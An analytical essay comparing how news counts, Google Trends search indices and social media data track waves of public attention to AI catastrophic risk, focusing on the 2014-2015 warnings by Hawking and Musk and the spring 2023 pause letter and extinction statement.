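# Whether news, search and social media agree on when attention to AI risk rose and fell

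## What news counts, search indices and social media data measure

Some researchers, company heads and politicians think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, either because people lose control of very capable systems or because someone uses them to do enormous harm. Public attention to this idea has come in bursts. It rose when well-known scientists and technologists issued warnings in 2014 and 2015. It rose again in spring 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 (the pause letter). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI (the extinction statement). Attention surged again in 2025, and there was new alarm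 in September 2026.

An attention wave is a rise in attention to a subject above its usual level, or baseline, followed by a peak and a fall. Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they use indicators, which are regularly measured series that stand in for it, such as the number of articles published each month. The common indicators come from news archives, Google's search data and social media platforms. For each one, researchers need a query, meaning the words or topic used to select relevant articles, searches or posts. Each indicator reflects a different group of people doing a different thing, so two indicators can disagree about the same wave even if neither is faulty.

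### Article counts and shares

A news archive is a searchable store of articles. According to UNC Libraries' *What is Factiva?*, two large commercial archives are Factiva, with over 32,000 newspapers, newswires, magazines and other sources, and Nexis Uni, the academic edition of LexisNexis, with more than 15,000. Media Cloud is a free alternative run by a non-profit and two American universities. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive holds more than 1.8 billion online stories and adds almost 400,000 a day.

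Someone searching Media Cloud chooses a query, a set of outlets and a range of dates. For each day, the tool returns the number of stories whose text matches the query and the percentage of all stories from those outlets that they make up. Researchers can use either figure, and they often group the days into months.

Comparing raw counts across years is risky because they change whenever the archive does. Media Cloud says on its website that it has data for an outlet only from when it began collecting that outlet's feed. It added large batches of outlets in 2013 and 2017, and its intake has fallen since 2022. Bermejo and colleagues do not know why it fell, but they suspect that websites now block automated collection more strictly because of generative AI, or that fewer sites offer the feeds Media Cloud depends on. A raw count of stories about AI risk from 2015 to 2026 would mix these changes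 in the archive with real changes in coverage. Dividing by the total number of stories removes much of the problem, though the mix of outlets still changes. Factiva and Nexis Uni have a related weakness, since they gain and lose titles as their licences with publishers change. The appendix to *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases* compares the two to document how much the available sources, and therefore the search results, vary over time.

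Share of coverage can mean articles on a subject divided by all articles in the archive, or divided by all articles that mention AI. The choice can greatly change how large a wave of attention appears. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles about AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites for the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the proportion containing language of danger, risk, crime or deception rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That works out to roughly 50 such articles a month before the launch and 377 after. Their number therefore rose more than sevenfold, while their share of AI coverage rose by about a fifth.

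News counts also depend on how the data are cleaned. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 pages, then removed 4,827 complete or near-complete duplicates, 4,525 pages whose body text never mentioned AI, and 132 that were not in English, which left 39%. Even after cleaning, a query for AI risk returns many articles that are not about catastrophe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with a repository of academic papers on AI risk and found that journalists lean towards tangible harms such as misuse, misinformation, and social and economic damage. A month's count of "AI risk" articles may therefore be high because of stories about deepfakes and fraud.

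An article count records the decisions of editors and reporters and includes no information about readers. A front-page investigation adds as much to the count as a passing mention in a business column.

### The search index

Google Trends is a free tool that shows how often people search for something, without giving the number of searches. Its score, the search index, runs from 0 to 100. Google draws a sample of searches, divides those that match the query by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result. If s(t) is the query's share of searches in period t, then

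score(t) = 100 × s(t) ÷ (the highest value of s in the chosen window).

The highest point in the window always scores 100, so every other score depends on where the window begins and ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query made up 4 of every million searches in its best month of 2015, 40 in 2023 and 80 in 2026. The 2015 peak would score 100 in a window ending in 2016, 10 in one ending in 2024 and 5 in one ending in 2026, although the 2015 searches are the same in all three. Extending the window from 2024 to 2026 would also lower the 2023 peak from 100 to 50. In a lesson for journalists in Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, learners lengthen the time range and see the 100 move to another date. The window also affects the detail. Kwak, An and colleagues (2018), in *What We Read, What We Search*, could get daily values from a seven-month window, but longer windows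 give weekly values, and separate windows must be recalibrated to put them on one scale.

Because the score is a share of all searches, it can fall while searches for the query rise, if total searches grow faster. Google drops repeated searches by one person over a short period, leaves out searches generated by its own AI products, and shows queries with very few searches as 0. It also adds random noise to protect privacy. The noise is most visible when search interest is low, so an isolated spike in a rare query may be only noise. For AI risk, this matters most in the early years, when a narrow query could easily have scored near 0.

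A search index also depends on how the query is worded. Google recommends choosing a "topic" over a "term" where possible, because a topic covers different spellings, languages and names for the same thing. A term such as "AI extinction" misses searches for "will AI kill us all".

The search index reflects people who looked something up on Google. They may have been frightened, sceptical or doing homework, and Google warns that the tool is no substitute for a poll. The index misses people who heard about the extinction statement on the radio and felt no need to know more, as well as people who asked a chatbot instead. The second group was surely far smaller in 2015 than it is now, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing early waves with late ones.

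### Posts, views and followers

On social media, the measure most similar to an article count is a post count, the number of messages in a day or month that match a query. Views and interactions measure what an audience did with posts, though a platform's ranking software largely determines who sees them. A follower total hardly falls when attention does, because an account that gained a million followers in spring 2023 still has most of them a year later. Follower data can show a wave of attention only through the number gained per week or month.

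Social media post counts reflect a narrower group than a platform's users, most of whom read far more than they write. Access rules narrow the group further. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a study of when large American firms take public positions, uses Facebook posts collected through Meta's research library. That library lets researchers download posts only from prominent accounts, meaning pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and personal profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers.

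NewsWhip's *What are the metrics in the Timeline widget?* defines "public interest" as the Facebook interactions an article receives plus its shares by influential Twitter accounts. The media-monitoring firm plots this beside the number of articles published. Because the measure consists of reactions to articles, it can show how strongly an audience responded to coverage but not whether public attention rose before the news did.

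Social media series also break off. Bermejo and colleagues describe a "post-API age" in which researchers can no longer pull rich data from Facebook or X because the platforms have closed their data interfaces. A method that worked well for 2015 may therefore be impossible to repeat for 2026.

### Three tests of agreement

To ask whether two indicators "agree" is to ask several questions at once, and it helps to separate them.

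The timing test compares when attention began to rise and when it peaked in each source. The onset is the first period in which an indicator rises above its baseline by a margin fixed in advance, and the peak date is the period of its highest value. Two sources pass if their onsets and peaks fall close together, and how close depends on the data's time resolution. Monthly series cannot show that news ran a week ahead of search. Even a finer method such as cross-correlation, which shifts one series along the other to find the best fit, cannot recover the timing within each month from monthly totals.

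A wave's height is how far its peak rises above the baseline. Articles, index points and posts have no common unit, so the height test checks whether the waves rank in the same order in each source. Four waves can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated sources would match by chance about once in 24 times. With only two waves, they would match half the time, so a match is weak evidence.

The decay test compares half-lives, where a half-life is the time an indicator takes to fall halfway from its peak to its baseline. If a newspaper usually runs 20 articles a month on a subject and reaches 120 at the peak, the half-life is the time from the peak until the count first drops to 70. Researchers can also fit a decay curve to the whole fall, which helps with noisy data. Both methods depend on the baseline. If a wave of attention leaves coverage permanently higher, the count may never fall halfway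 back to its old baseline.

A single correlation coefficient is not enough to show whether two sources agree. Conway and colleagues compared the number of corporate stances they found each quarter in news articles and press releases with the number they found on Facebook, and got a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.15 for immigration, based on only seven Facebook posts, and 0.90 for abortion, based on four. With so few posts, a handful in the right quarter can produce a high correlation. The series were also standardised before the comparison, which removes differences in magnitude between them.

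A study by Kwak and colleagues is closer to the height test, though it ranks countries rather than waves. It compared the foreign countries that the media in each of 193 countries covered between March 2016 and April 2017 with those that people there searched for. Countries that received more news coverage also tended to receive more searches, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.66. Yet in 63.2% of cases the media and the public put different countries first. Two sources can therefore broadly agree on a ranking but disagree about what comes first, and for AI risk most people want to know which wave was highest.

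### Finding peaks by rule

People who pick out peaks on a chart by eye tend to find the ones they expect, so someone who knows when the pause letter appeared is likely to find a peak there. Conway and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed rule. They wanted to know whether firms speak out when an issue is getting public attention. For each of nine subjects of American political dispute (abortion, climate change, gender, guns, immigration, LGBTQ issues, the minimum wage, race and voting), they built one monthly series of Factiva article counts and another of Google Trends scores, covering the 210 months from January 2008 to June 2025.

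1. Fit a regression that predicts the normal level for each month. It uses a curved time trend and the month of the year, and it fits each third of the period separately.
2. Smooth the predictions by replacing each with the average of five months: the month itself, the two before and the two after.
3. Mark every month in which the actual value exceeds the smoothed prediction by more than two standard deviations. Adjoining marked months form one peak.
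4. Merge peaks that lie three months or less apart, and keep at most the ten highest in each series.

There were 48 peaks in the news and 40 in searches. They lasted 1.7 months on average, and 65 of the 88 lasted a single month. To check the peaks, the team gave their dates to ChatGPT and Gemini and asked for an event that could explain each one. The two named the same event for all but three peaks. This agreement is limited support for the peaks, because some prominent event on guns or immigration can be found for almost any month.

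Conway and colleagues list 40 news peaks and 38 search peaks, after dropping any within six months of another on the same subject. They do not report how many coincide, but matching the lists gives 16 pairs that start in the same month on the same subject. If the peaks had fallen at random over the 210 months, fewer than one pair would have matched on average. Three more pairs start one month apart, and the search peak came first in all three. They concern guns after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, the minimum wage in early 2021, and immigration in early 2025.

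The agreement is real but varies by topic. All three search peaks for abortion have a match. Climate change and gender have no matches, although some may be among the dropped peaks. Five of the 16 matches are LGBTQ peaks in June, which is Pride Month. The regression adjusts for the time of year, but the five-month smoothing then spreads that adjustment over the neighbouring months, which is probably why an annual event still produces peaks above the threshold.

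The matched pairs also show how sources can pass the timing test and do badly on decay. Eleven of the 16 have the same length in both series, but ten of those are single-month peaks, which is the shortest length monthly data can show. Among the six pairs in which at least one source stayed high for longer than a month, only one has equal lengths (guns, February 2018, two months each). These are the other five:

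| Subject and starting month | Months above threshold, news | Months above threshold, searches |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, May 2010 | 3 | 1 |
| LGBTQ, June 2016 | 1 | 6 |
| Guns, August 2019 | 1 | 5 |
| Race, June 2020 | 4 | 1 |
| Abortion, May 2022 | 7 | 3 |

News outlasted searches three times and searches outlasted news twice, so neither consistently lasts longer. Time above a threshold is only roughly comparable to the half-life, and merging can lengthen it by joining two bursts separated by a lull, so the six months for LGBTQ searches may not reflect steady interest. Even so, a shared starting month is a poor guide to how long interest will last.

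The lists don't include the heights of the peaks, so the height test has to wait. The rule compares each series with its own trend, so its results don't depend on scale, and halving every Google score would produce the same peaks.

Applying the rule to AI risk would take some care. A wave that builds over a year or more may be partly absorbed into the fitted trend. If the standard deviation comes from the whole series, a huge recent wave raises the threshold for a small early one, so the rule could miss the warnings of 2014 and 2015. The newest wave is also hard to measure, because the smoothing needs data from two later months and the half-life cannot be calculated until attention has fallen.

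### The published evidence on AI risk

No published study appears to compare news, search and social media data for all of the AI risk waves. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) is the closest in design. It tracks mentions of risk over time in five data sources, including news, TikTok and Reddit, but it is about language models in health. Mentions of risks to individuals rose slightly overall but fell on TikTok, which hints that channels can move in opposite directions. However, the TikTok series ends in August 2024 because of an unresolved error in the platform's data interface.

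Ryazanov and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the language of danger in AI news changed around one event, the launch of ChatGPT. Two annotators read 400 sentences containing such language, half from before the launch and half from after. The share presenting AI as the source of danger rose from 35% to 64% according to one annotator and from 31% to 67.5% according to the other. Much of the increase came from fraud and abuse, and some from broad threats that the articles left unspecified. The researchers also plot article numbers against Google Trends scores and observe that they follow the same pattern, but they compare them only by eye, and the searches are for "AI" and "ChatGPT", not for risk. The article numbers are not fully independent of Google either, since the team found the articles through Google Search and could not rule out that it favours recent results. The abstract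 gives the rise in articles as tenfold, while the monthly averages show a little over sixfold. The data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they cover the rise in attention and almost none of the decline.

Most other work is narrower still. In their review, Ryazanov and colleagues found that six of the most comprehensive studies of AI in the news draw mainly on one paper, *The New York Times*. Whether one paper can represent the press depends on the subject. Atkinson, Lovett and Baumgartner tested this with 90 keyword searches and monthly story counts from 12 American news sources going back to 1980, and describe the conditions under which a single national news agenda does or does not exist.

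## The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The wave of attention in 2014 and 2015 followed public statements by well-known people rather than an accident or a new product. Most of the statements have exact dates, so researchers could in principle check how news, searches and social media responded to each one. The published studies are too coarse for that, but several cover those years.

### The sequence of statements

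On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by four scientists: the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They were responding to *Transcendence*, a new Hollywood film about AI, and wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". Nerlich (2023) quotes the warning in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British press coverage.

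In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines far more intelligent than people might arrive this century and that many of the possible outcomes end in humanity's destruction. On 3 August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to Emerj, an AI research firm, Musk's earlier comments about AI had drawn little media attention.

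In October Musk told students at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". The security company Sophos was still quoting the remark the following February, in *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (2015). On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The science writer Michael Shermer sets this line beside Musk's tweet in *Apocalypse A.I.* The same month, a contributor to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) wrote that Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book had "the media buzzing".

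In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI research and held a conference in Puerto Rico, and Musk donated money for work on AI safety. Emerj notes that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also voiced worries about AI that month in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. The letter was milder than Musk's warnings. A commentator in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) points out that the accompanying research agenda mentions an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, only at the end and with apparent scepticism.

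The institute published a second open letter in late July 2015. It warned of a military AI arms race and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than 1,000 scientists signed it. The two letters are easy to confuse because Hawking and Musk signed both. Nerlich, for example, places the weapons letter at the start of the year. But the letters are about different dangers, so an indicator that doesn't separate them won't clearly show what people were worried about in 2015.

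### "Killer robots" in the American press

The largest news study covering these months comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) examines which storylines, or frames, the media use when they write about AI. The researchers searched 7.9 million English-language articles in LexisNexis, published by 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mention AI. They then searched these for four frames: AI as a race between rivals ("Competition"), a source of wealth ("Economic Gold Rush"), a destroyer of jobs ("World Without Work"), and "Killer Robots". Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6%, used any of the four, and 480 used Killer Robots.

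As a share of articles that mention AI, Killer Robots peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as Competition. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four, at 0.2%.

The frame is officially about weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision, rather than AI catastrophe, but its query could match articles on either subject. An article counted if it mentioned AI along with any of a list of terms. Some of these concern weapons ("autonomous weapons", "laws of war", the number of a Pentagon directive). Writers use others, such as "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "human control", for both subjects, and "autonomy" could appear in an article about self-driving cars. An article also counted if "ban" or "prohibition" appeared close to a mention of AI.

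So the 2015 peak could come from the weapons letter, from the warnings about extinction, or from both. Imbrie and colleagues favour the weapons explanation because the peak coincided with a burst of activity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but it coincided just as well with the warnings of Musk and Hawking. Articles in this frame mention Musk more often than anyone else, but that doesn't settle the question, because he had signed the weapons letter and signed another in 2017. Anyone with access to the same archive could settle it by dropping the weapons terms from the search patterns, which Imbrie and colleagues have published, and checking whether 2015 still stands out.

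There is also a problem with the denominator. Killer Robots, World Without Work and Competition all peaked in 2015 as shares of AI coverage. Perhaps journalists really were unusually interested in war, unemployment and extinction that year. But three quite different subjects would also peak together if AI articles of other kinds multiplied afterwards, and that certainly happened. Working back from the percentages, about 56,000 of the 125,567 AI articles date from 2020 alone. Many of the articles in the archive are company announcements, which hardly ever mention killer robots, as a comparison of seven of its biggest sources of AI articles shows:

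| Source | Share of all AI articles | Share of Killer Robots articles |
|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 28% | 5.6% |
| PRWeb | 10% | 1.7% |
| Morningstar | 8% | 0.8% |
| Forbes | 6% | 9.0% |
| TheStreet.com | 6% | 2.5% |
| Business Wire | 5% | 0.2% |
| The New York Times | 3% | 25.2% |

Three press release distributors, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supply 43% of the AI articles but under 8% of those with the Killer Robots frame. *The New York Times* supplies a quarter of the Killer Robots articles, and the frame appears in about 3% of its AI coverage, compared with less than 0.1% for PR Newswire. If press releases made up a growing part of the archive after 2015, the frame's share would have dropped even without any change in newspaper coverage. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for changes in the sources that LexisNexis offers, though they say their main conclusions hold with or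 without the outlets that appear only in 2020. The archive also lacks *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

The queries probably missed many articles too. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 AI articles and judged that the queries had overlooked a frame in six, or 2.4%. At that rate, the queries would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles without a recorded frame, nearly as many as the 3,207 they caught. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000, and it covers all four frames. These misses matter only if the queries missed more articles in some years than in others, and nobody has checked that.

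### Thirty years of one newspaper

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, separated the dangers that the Killer Robots query combines. From the more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016, they extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. The list has separate items for loss of control, military uses of AI, and a "singularity" that harms humanity. For each year, the indicator for a concern is the percentage of AI articles with at least one paragraph expressing it.

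Loss of control rose to more than three times its share of the newspaper's AI coverage in the 1980s. This is the clearest evidence that the fear itself, and not just talk of robots and weapons, took up more of that coverage. However, Fast and Horvitz compare recent years with the 1980s, and this comparison doesn't show whether 2015 was higher than 2013. Part of the increase also came before the warnings of 2014 and 2015. The newspaper's AI coverage began to rise steeply in late 2009, after advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists at Asilomar in California. One passage that Fast and Horvitz quote to illustrate fear of losing control comes from a 2009 article, five years before Hawking and his co-authors wrote theirs.

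The workers also found few mentions of loss of control, 231 in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average. Because the concerns were so sparse, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one worker had marked it. When they tested this rule on military uses, 81% of the paragraphs it counted did express the concern. If the rate is similar for loss of control, over 40 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. The concerns are also hard to separate. The paper uses a 2015 passage on why "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry as an example of a different concern, that machines lack ethics.

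The series is yearly and ends in mid-2016, so it can show a rise but hardly a peak. *The New York Times* is its only source and also supplies a quarter of the Killer Robots articles in the LexisNexis study, so some of the two studies' agreement that worry was high around 2015 comes from the same newspaper's coverage.

For a third news series, Nerlich searched Nexis for English-language news containing both "existential risk" and AI or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 articles since 2005 and saw "a real uptick" from around 2017, but did not mention a peak in 2015. These are raw counts from an archive that changes over time, and the chart runs to June 2023, by which time the counts were so high that an early bump would look tiny. The wording of the query probably matters more. Musk spoke of an existential "threat", of nukes and of demons, and Hawking of the end of the human race.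 Their famous lines from 2014 do not contain the phrase "existential risk", so the query finds articles about them only if the journalist added it.

### Reddit, Twitter and the missing search data

Fast and Horvitz checked whether the trend in *The New York Times* also appeared on Reddit. They trained a simple text classifier on the paragraphs that the workers had labelled, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". When they checked 100 posts by hand, the classifier's precision was 0.8, so about four in five of the posts it flagged did express a fear of losing control. The share of AI posts expressing this fear followed the same course as in the newspaper.

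Fast and Horvitz's work comes closest to a published comparison of news and social media for 2014 and 2015, and it suggests that the two agreed, but the evidence is weak. They judged the match by eye from a handful of yearly points, and any two series that both rise over six years will look alike, whatever caused the rises. Their classifier was trained to recognise fear of losing control using text from *The New York Times*, so it was best at finding posts that resembled the newspaper's writing, and some of those posts may have been discussing its articles.

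Twitter data date the change slightly more precisely. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied tweets from 2007 to 2018 and found that Twitter users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, an association that became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attribute the change to experts taking public positions, since no disaster had occurred that could have caused it. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, gives a similar account of the years 2014 to 2018, though he doubts that these commentators, who were experts in other fields, knew much about AI.

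The other early Twitter studies have no tweets from 2014 or 2015. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) uses 2.3 million tweets, all from February 2017 because of Twitter's download limits, and its Reddit posts begin in November 2016. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) uses 300 tweets collected over three weeks in April and May 2019. Of these, 172 were about AI, and eight of the 172 touched on existential risk. That gives a rough idea of the level of attention in 2019, but there is no 2015 figure to compare it with.

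There seems to be no published series on searches about AI risk covering these two years. The AI Index's annual review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, includes monthly Google Trends scores for the United States back to 2004, but these are for phrases such as "machine learning", "big data" and "cloud computing". A second chart compares "artificial intelligence" with other technical terms. Interest in AI is a poor substitute for interest in AI risk, particularly in a period when the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. The report's news data, from the GDELT monitoring project, includes killer robots and autonomous weapons, which appeared in 0.99% of AI coverage, but it begins in January 2017. Brookings' *Views of AI, robots, and automation based on internet search data* covers only April 2017 to April 2018.

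Google Trends data goes back far enough to build the missing series, but a narrow query may have scored too close to 0 in 2014 to be of much use.

### Hawking's article and Musk's remarks

Someone who worked in 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, later recalled in an online discussion that the Hawking article had a negligible impact and Musk's remarks had a huge one. If that is right, the wave started several months after the first warning.

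Other evidence also links the rise in attention to Musk. The University of Georgia newsletter, written during the wave, says he arguably set off the flurry of articles with his MIT interview. Emerj argues that his celebrity brought the subject from specialist blogs into the news. Nerlich finds his name more often in British papers from 2015 onwards. The timing of Neri and Cozman's Twitter findings fits too, since the change they describe came at least five months after the article in *The Independent*.

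Still, this is one person's memory. Staff at a small institute that had worried about AI for years would notice new donors, journalists' calls and invitations, which may not follow what the public reads. The recollection also concerns Hawking's article, not his BBC interview. That interview fell in the same quarter as Musk's MIT remark, so a date given only by quarter can't separate their effects. In the same discussion, another participant replied that Musk had been reacting to *Superintelligence*, so some of his effect may belong to Bostrom. The former employee agreed that the book was extremely important.

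I would trust the recollection that the May article did little on its own, which is consistent with every dated source here, more than the recollection that Musk did much. The claim about Musk rests on people's impressions of the coverage, where his influence is hard to separate from that of Hawking, Bostrom and the January letter.

### The year and the month

The sources can be compared by year, and they mostly agree. In the LexisNexis study, the only one that dates a peak, the share of AI articles using the Killer Robots frame peaked in 2015, though that peak may be partly about weapons. Loss of control took up more of AI coverage in *The New York Times* in recent years than in the 1980s, and the Reddit series followed it up to 2015. On Twitter, existential risk became the usual association after the last quarter of 2014. Nerlich's count is the exception, but her query was badly suited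 to the language of the time.

Yearly totals can mislead about which month coverage peaked, because this wave spanned two calendar years. If coverage jumped in late October 2014, was heaviest in December and then ran at a moderate level through the following summer, yearly data would put the peak in 2015, although the busiest month fell in 2014. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, wrote on 24 May that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates, so roughly this pattern of continued coverage is plausible.

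Daily data could settle the question. Media Cloud's archive is relatively steady in 2014 and 2015, because its two big additions of outlets came in 2013 and 2017. A researcher could count stories in the week after each statement, with one query for extinction and another for weapons. For searches, a Google Trends window from July 2014 to January 2015 would give daily scores covering Musk's tweet, the MIT remark, the BBC interview and the first open letter. The article in *The Independent* falls just outside that window, so testing the claim that it did little would require a second, recalibrated one.

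## Spring 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

The spring 2023 wave left far more data than the warnings of 2014 and 2015, but its events came much closer together. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the extinction statement followed eleven weeks later, on 30 May. In between came the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a shutdown of AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and a Senate hearing, while millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Attention to AI risk was clearly high that spring, but it is much harder to tell whether it peaked once or twice, and whether the letter or the statement drew more of it.

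### The events

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), states that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". Its signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI.

On 29 March *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought a six-month pause was far too weak. He wanted all large training runs shut down and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, left Google and warned about the dangers of AI. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at a Senate hearing on how to regulate AI.

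The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its one sentence calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. News coverage continued into June. On 8 June many British newspapers reported that an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak thought AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years, and *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its 12 June issue.

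The extinction statement is a better marker of attention to catastrophe than the pause letter. Among signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) about their reasons for signing the letter, very few thought it might lead to a pause, and few said they agreed with all or even most of the text. Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the institute's newsletter, gives a broad set of reasons for the letter, including bias, misinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property and damage to jobs. An article about the letter may therefore never mention extinction, while one about the statement almost certainly will. A query built on "extinction" will favour the statement, and one built on "pause" will find little besides the letter.

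### Two dates for one letter

The pause letter is dated 22 March, and its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, counts the six months from that day. Its press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (21 September 2023) gives 22 September as the six-month mark.

The earliest dated public mentions of the letter come almost a week after 22 March. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) linked to it on a forum at 04:04 on 29 March, which was still the evening of 28 March in California if the forum's clock used universal time. *Fortune* published *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) at 6:34 a.m. New York time on 29 March, and Reuters published *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) the same day. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (Jess and Bayhan, 2024)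 dates the first mainstream coverage to 28 March.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the gap arose because someone shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended, and strangers then added false names to the list of signatories before the institute was ready to check them.

The time the public took to react to the pause letter depends on whether it is measured from 22, 28 or 29 March. If searches about AI risk had peaked on 30 March, a date invented for illustration, the lag would be eight days, two days or one. The extinction statement doesn't have this problem, because Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, covered it in *The New York Times* on the day of its release. If searches also peaked one day after the statement, a researcher who used the letter's printed date, 22 March,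 would conclude that people took eight days to react to the letter and one day to react to the statement, even though the true reaction times could be identical.

Jess and Bayhan relied on the letter's printed date, 22 March, when they suggested that its publication might explain a small cluster of negative posts about AI the next day. Hardly anyone on Twitter could have read the letter by then, unless it leaked much earlier than the press coverage suggests. GPT-4 had come out nine days before the posts and could have prompted them without the letter. For comparing sources, 28 or 29 March is a better starting point than 22 March.

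### ChatGPT in the same weeks

ChatGPT is the main reason any indicator from spring 2023 is hard to interpret. Interest in AI of every kind was rising, so results for an overly broad AI risk query will rise too, even if nobody had become more worried.

Attention to AI began rising well before the pause letter. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing with OpenAI's technology in early February, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users on 21 March. Columbia Journalism Review, using an archive of news broadcasts and tools from the GDELT monitoring project, found that television stations began to run stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023. Searches had also climbed by then. On 23 February, five weeks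 before the first reports of the pause letter, Stewart wrote in *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023) that public attention to AI seemed much higher than before ChatGPT.

The headline counts show how this can create a false peak. Suppose that in any month 5% of AI headlines (an invented figure) mention some risk or other and so match a broad query such as "AI" plus "risk". The query would have found about 37 headlines in December and 136 in February, nearly four times as many, even though the share mentioning risk had not changed.

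Dividing by all AI coverage removes this effect but introduces another. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 prompted many articles about its features, so the share of AI coverage devoted to risk could have fallen that week even as the number of articles about risk rose. The letter and the statement also generated AI coverage, some of it about OpenAI or regulation rather than danger, which enlarged the denominator at the same time. It is safer to show the number of articles about risk alongside the number about AI as a whole than to rely on either the count or the share.

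Broad search terms like "risk" also make coverage of AI risk harder to measure. Ryazanov and colleagues used FrameNet, a database that links words to the kinds of situations they evoke, to classify the language of danger in AI news before and after ChatGPT's launch. They found that warnings took up a much larger share of AI coverage after the launch. Language about a risky situation, which need not specify who or what is in danger, grew more than language about someone being at risk. AI appeared as part of the risky situation in only about 48% of cases. A query that matches "risk" anywhere in an article about AI will therefore pick up many sentences in which the danger comes from something else or has no stated source.

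Coders for *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) avoided the problem by reading Swedish articles and sorting them into those arguing about short-term risk, those arguing about long-term risk and those with no central argument about risk. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, but most had no central argument about risk. Most of the rise in risk articles concerned short-term dangers. Articles on long-term risk, including one that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, increased only modestly. This is good evidence that the total volume of AI coverage, or even of AI risk coverage, overstates how much attention to catastrophe grew. However, the published chart shows running totals, so a burst of articles appears only as a steeper stretch of the line, which makes it hard to see a separate peak for the letter or the statement.

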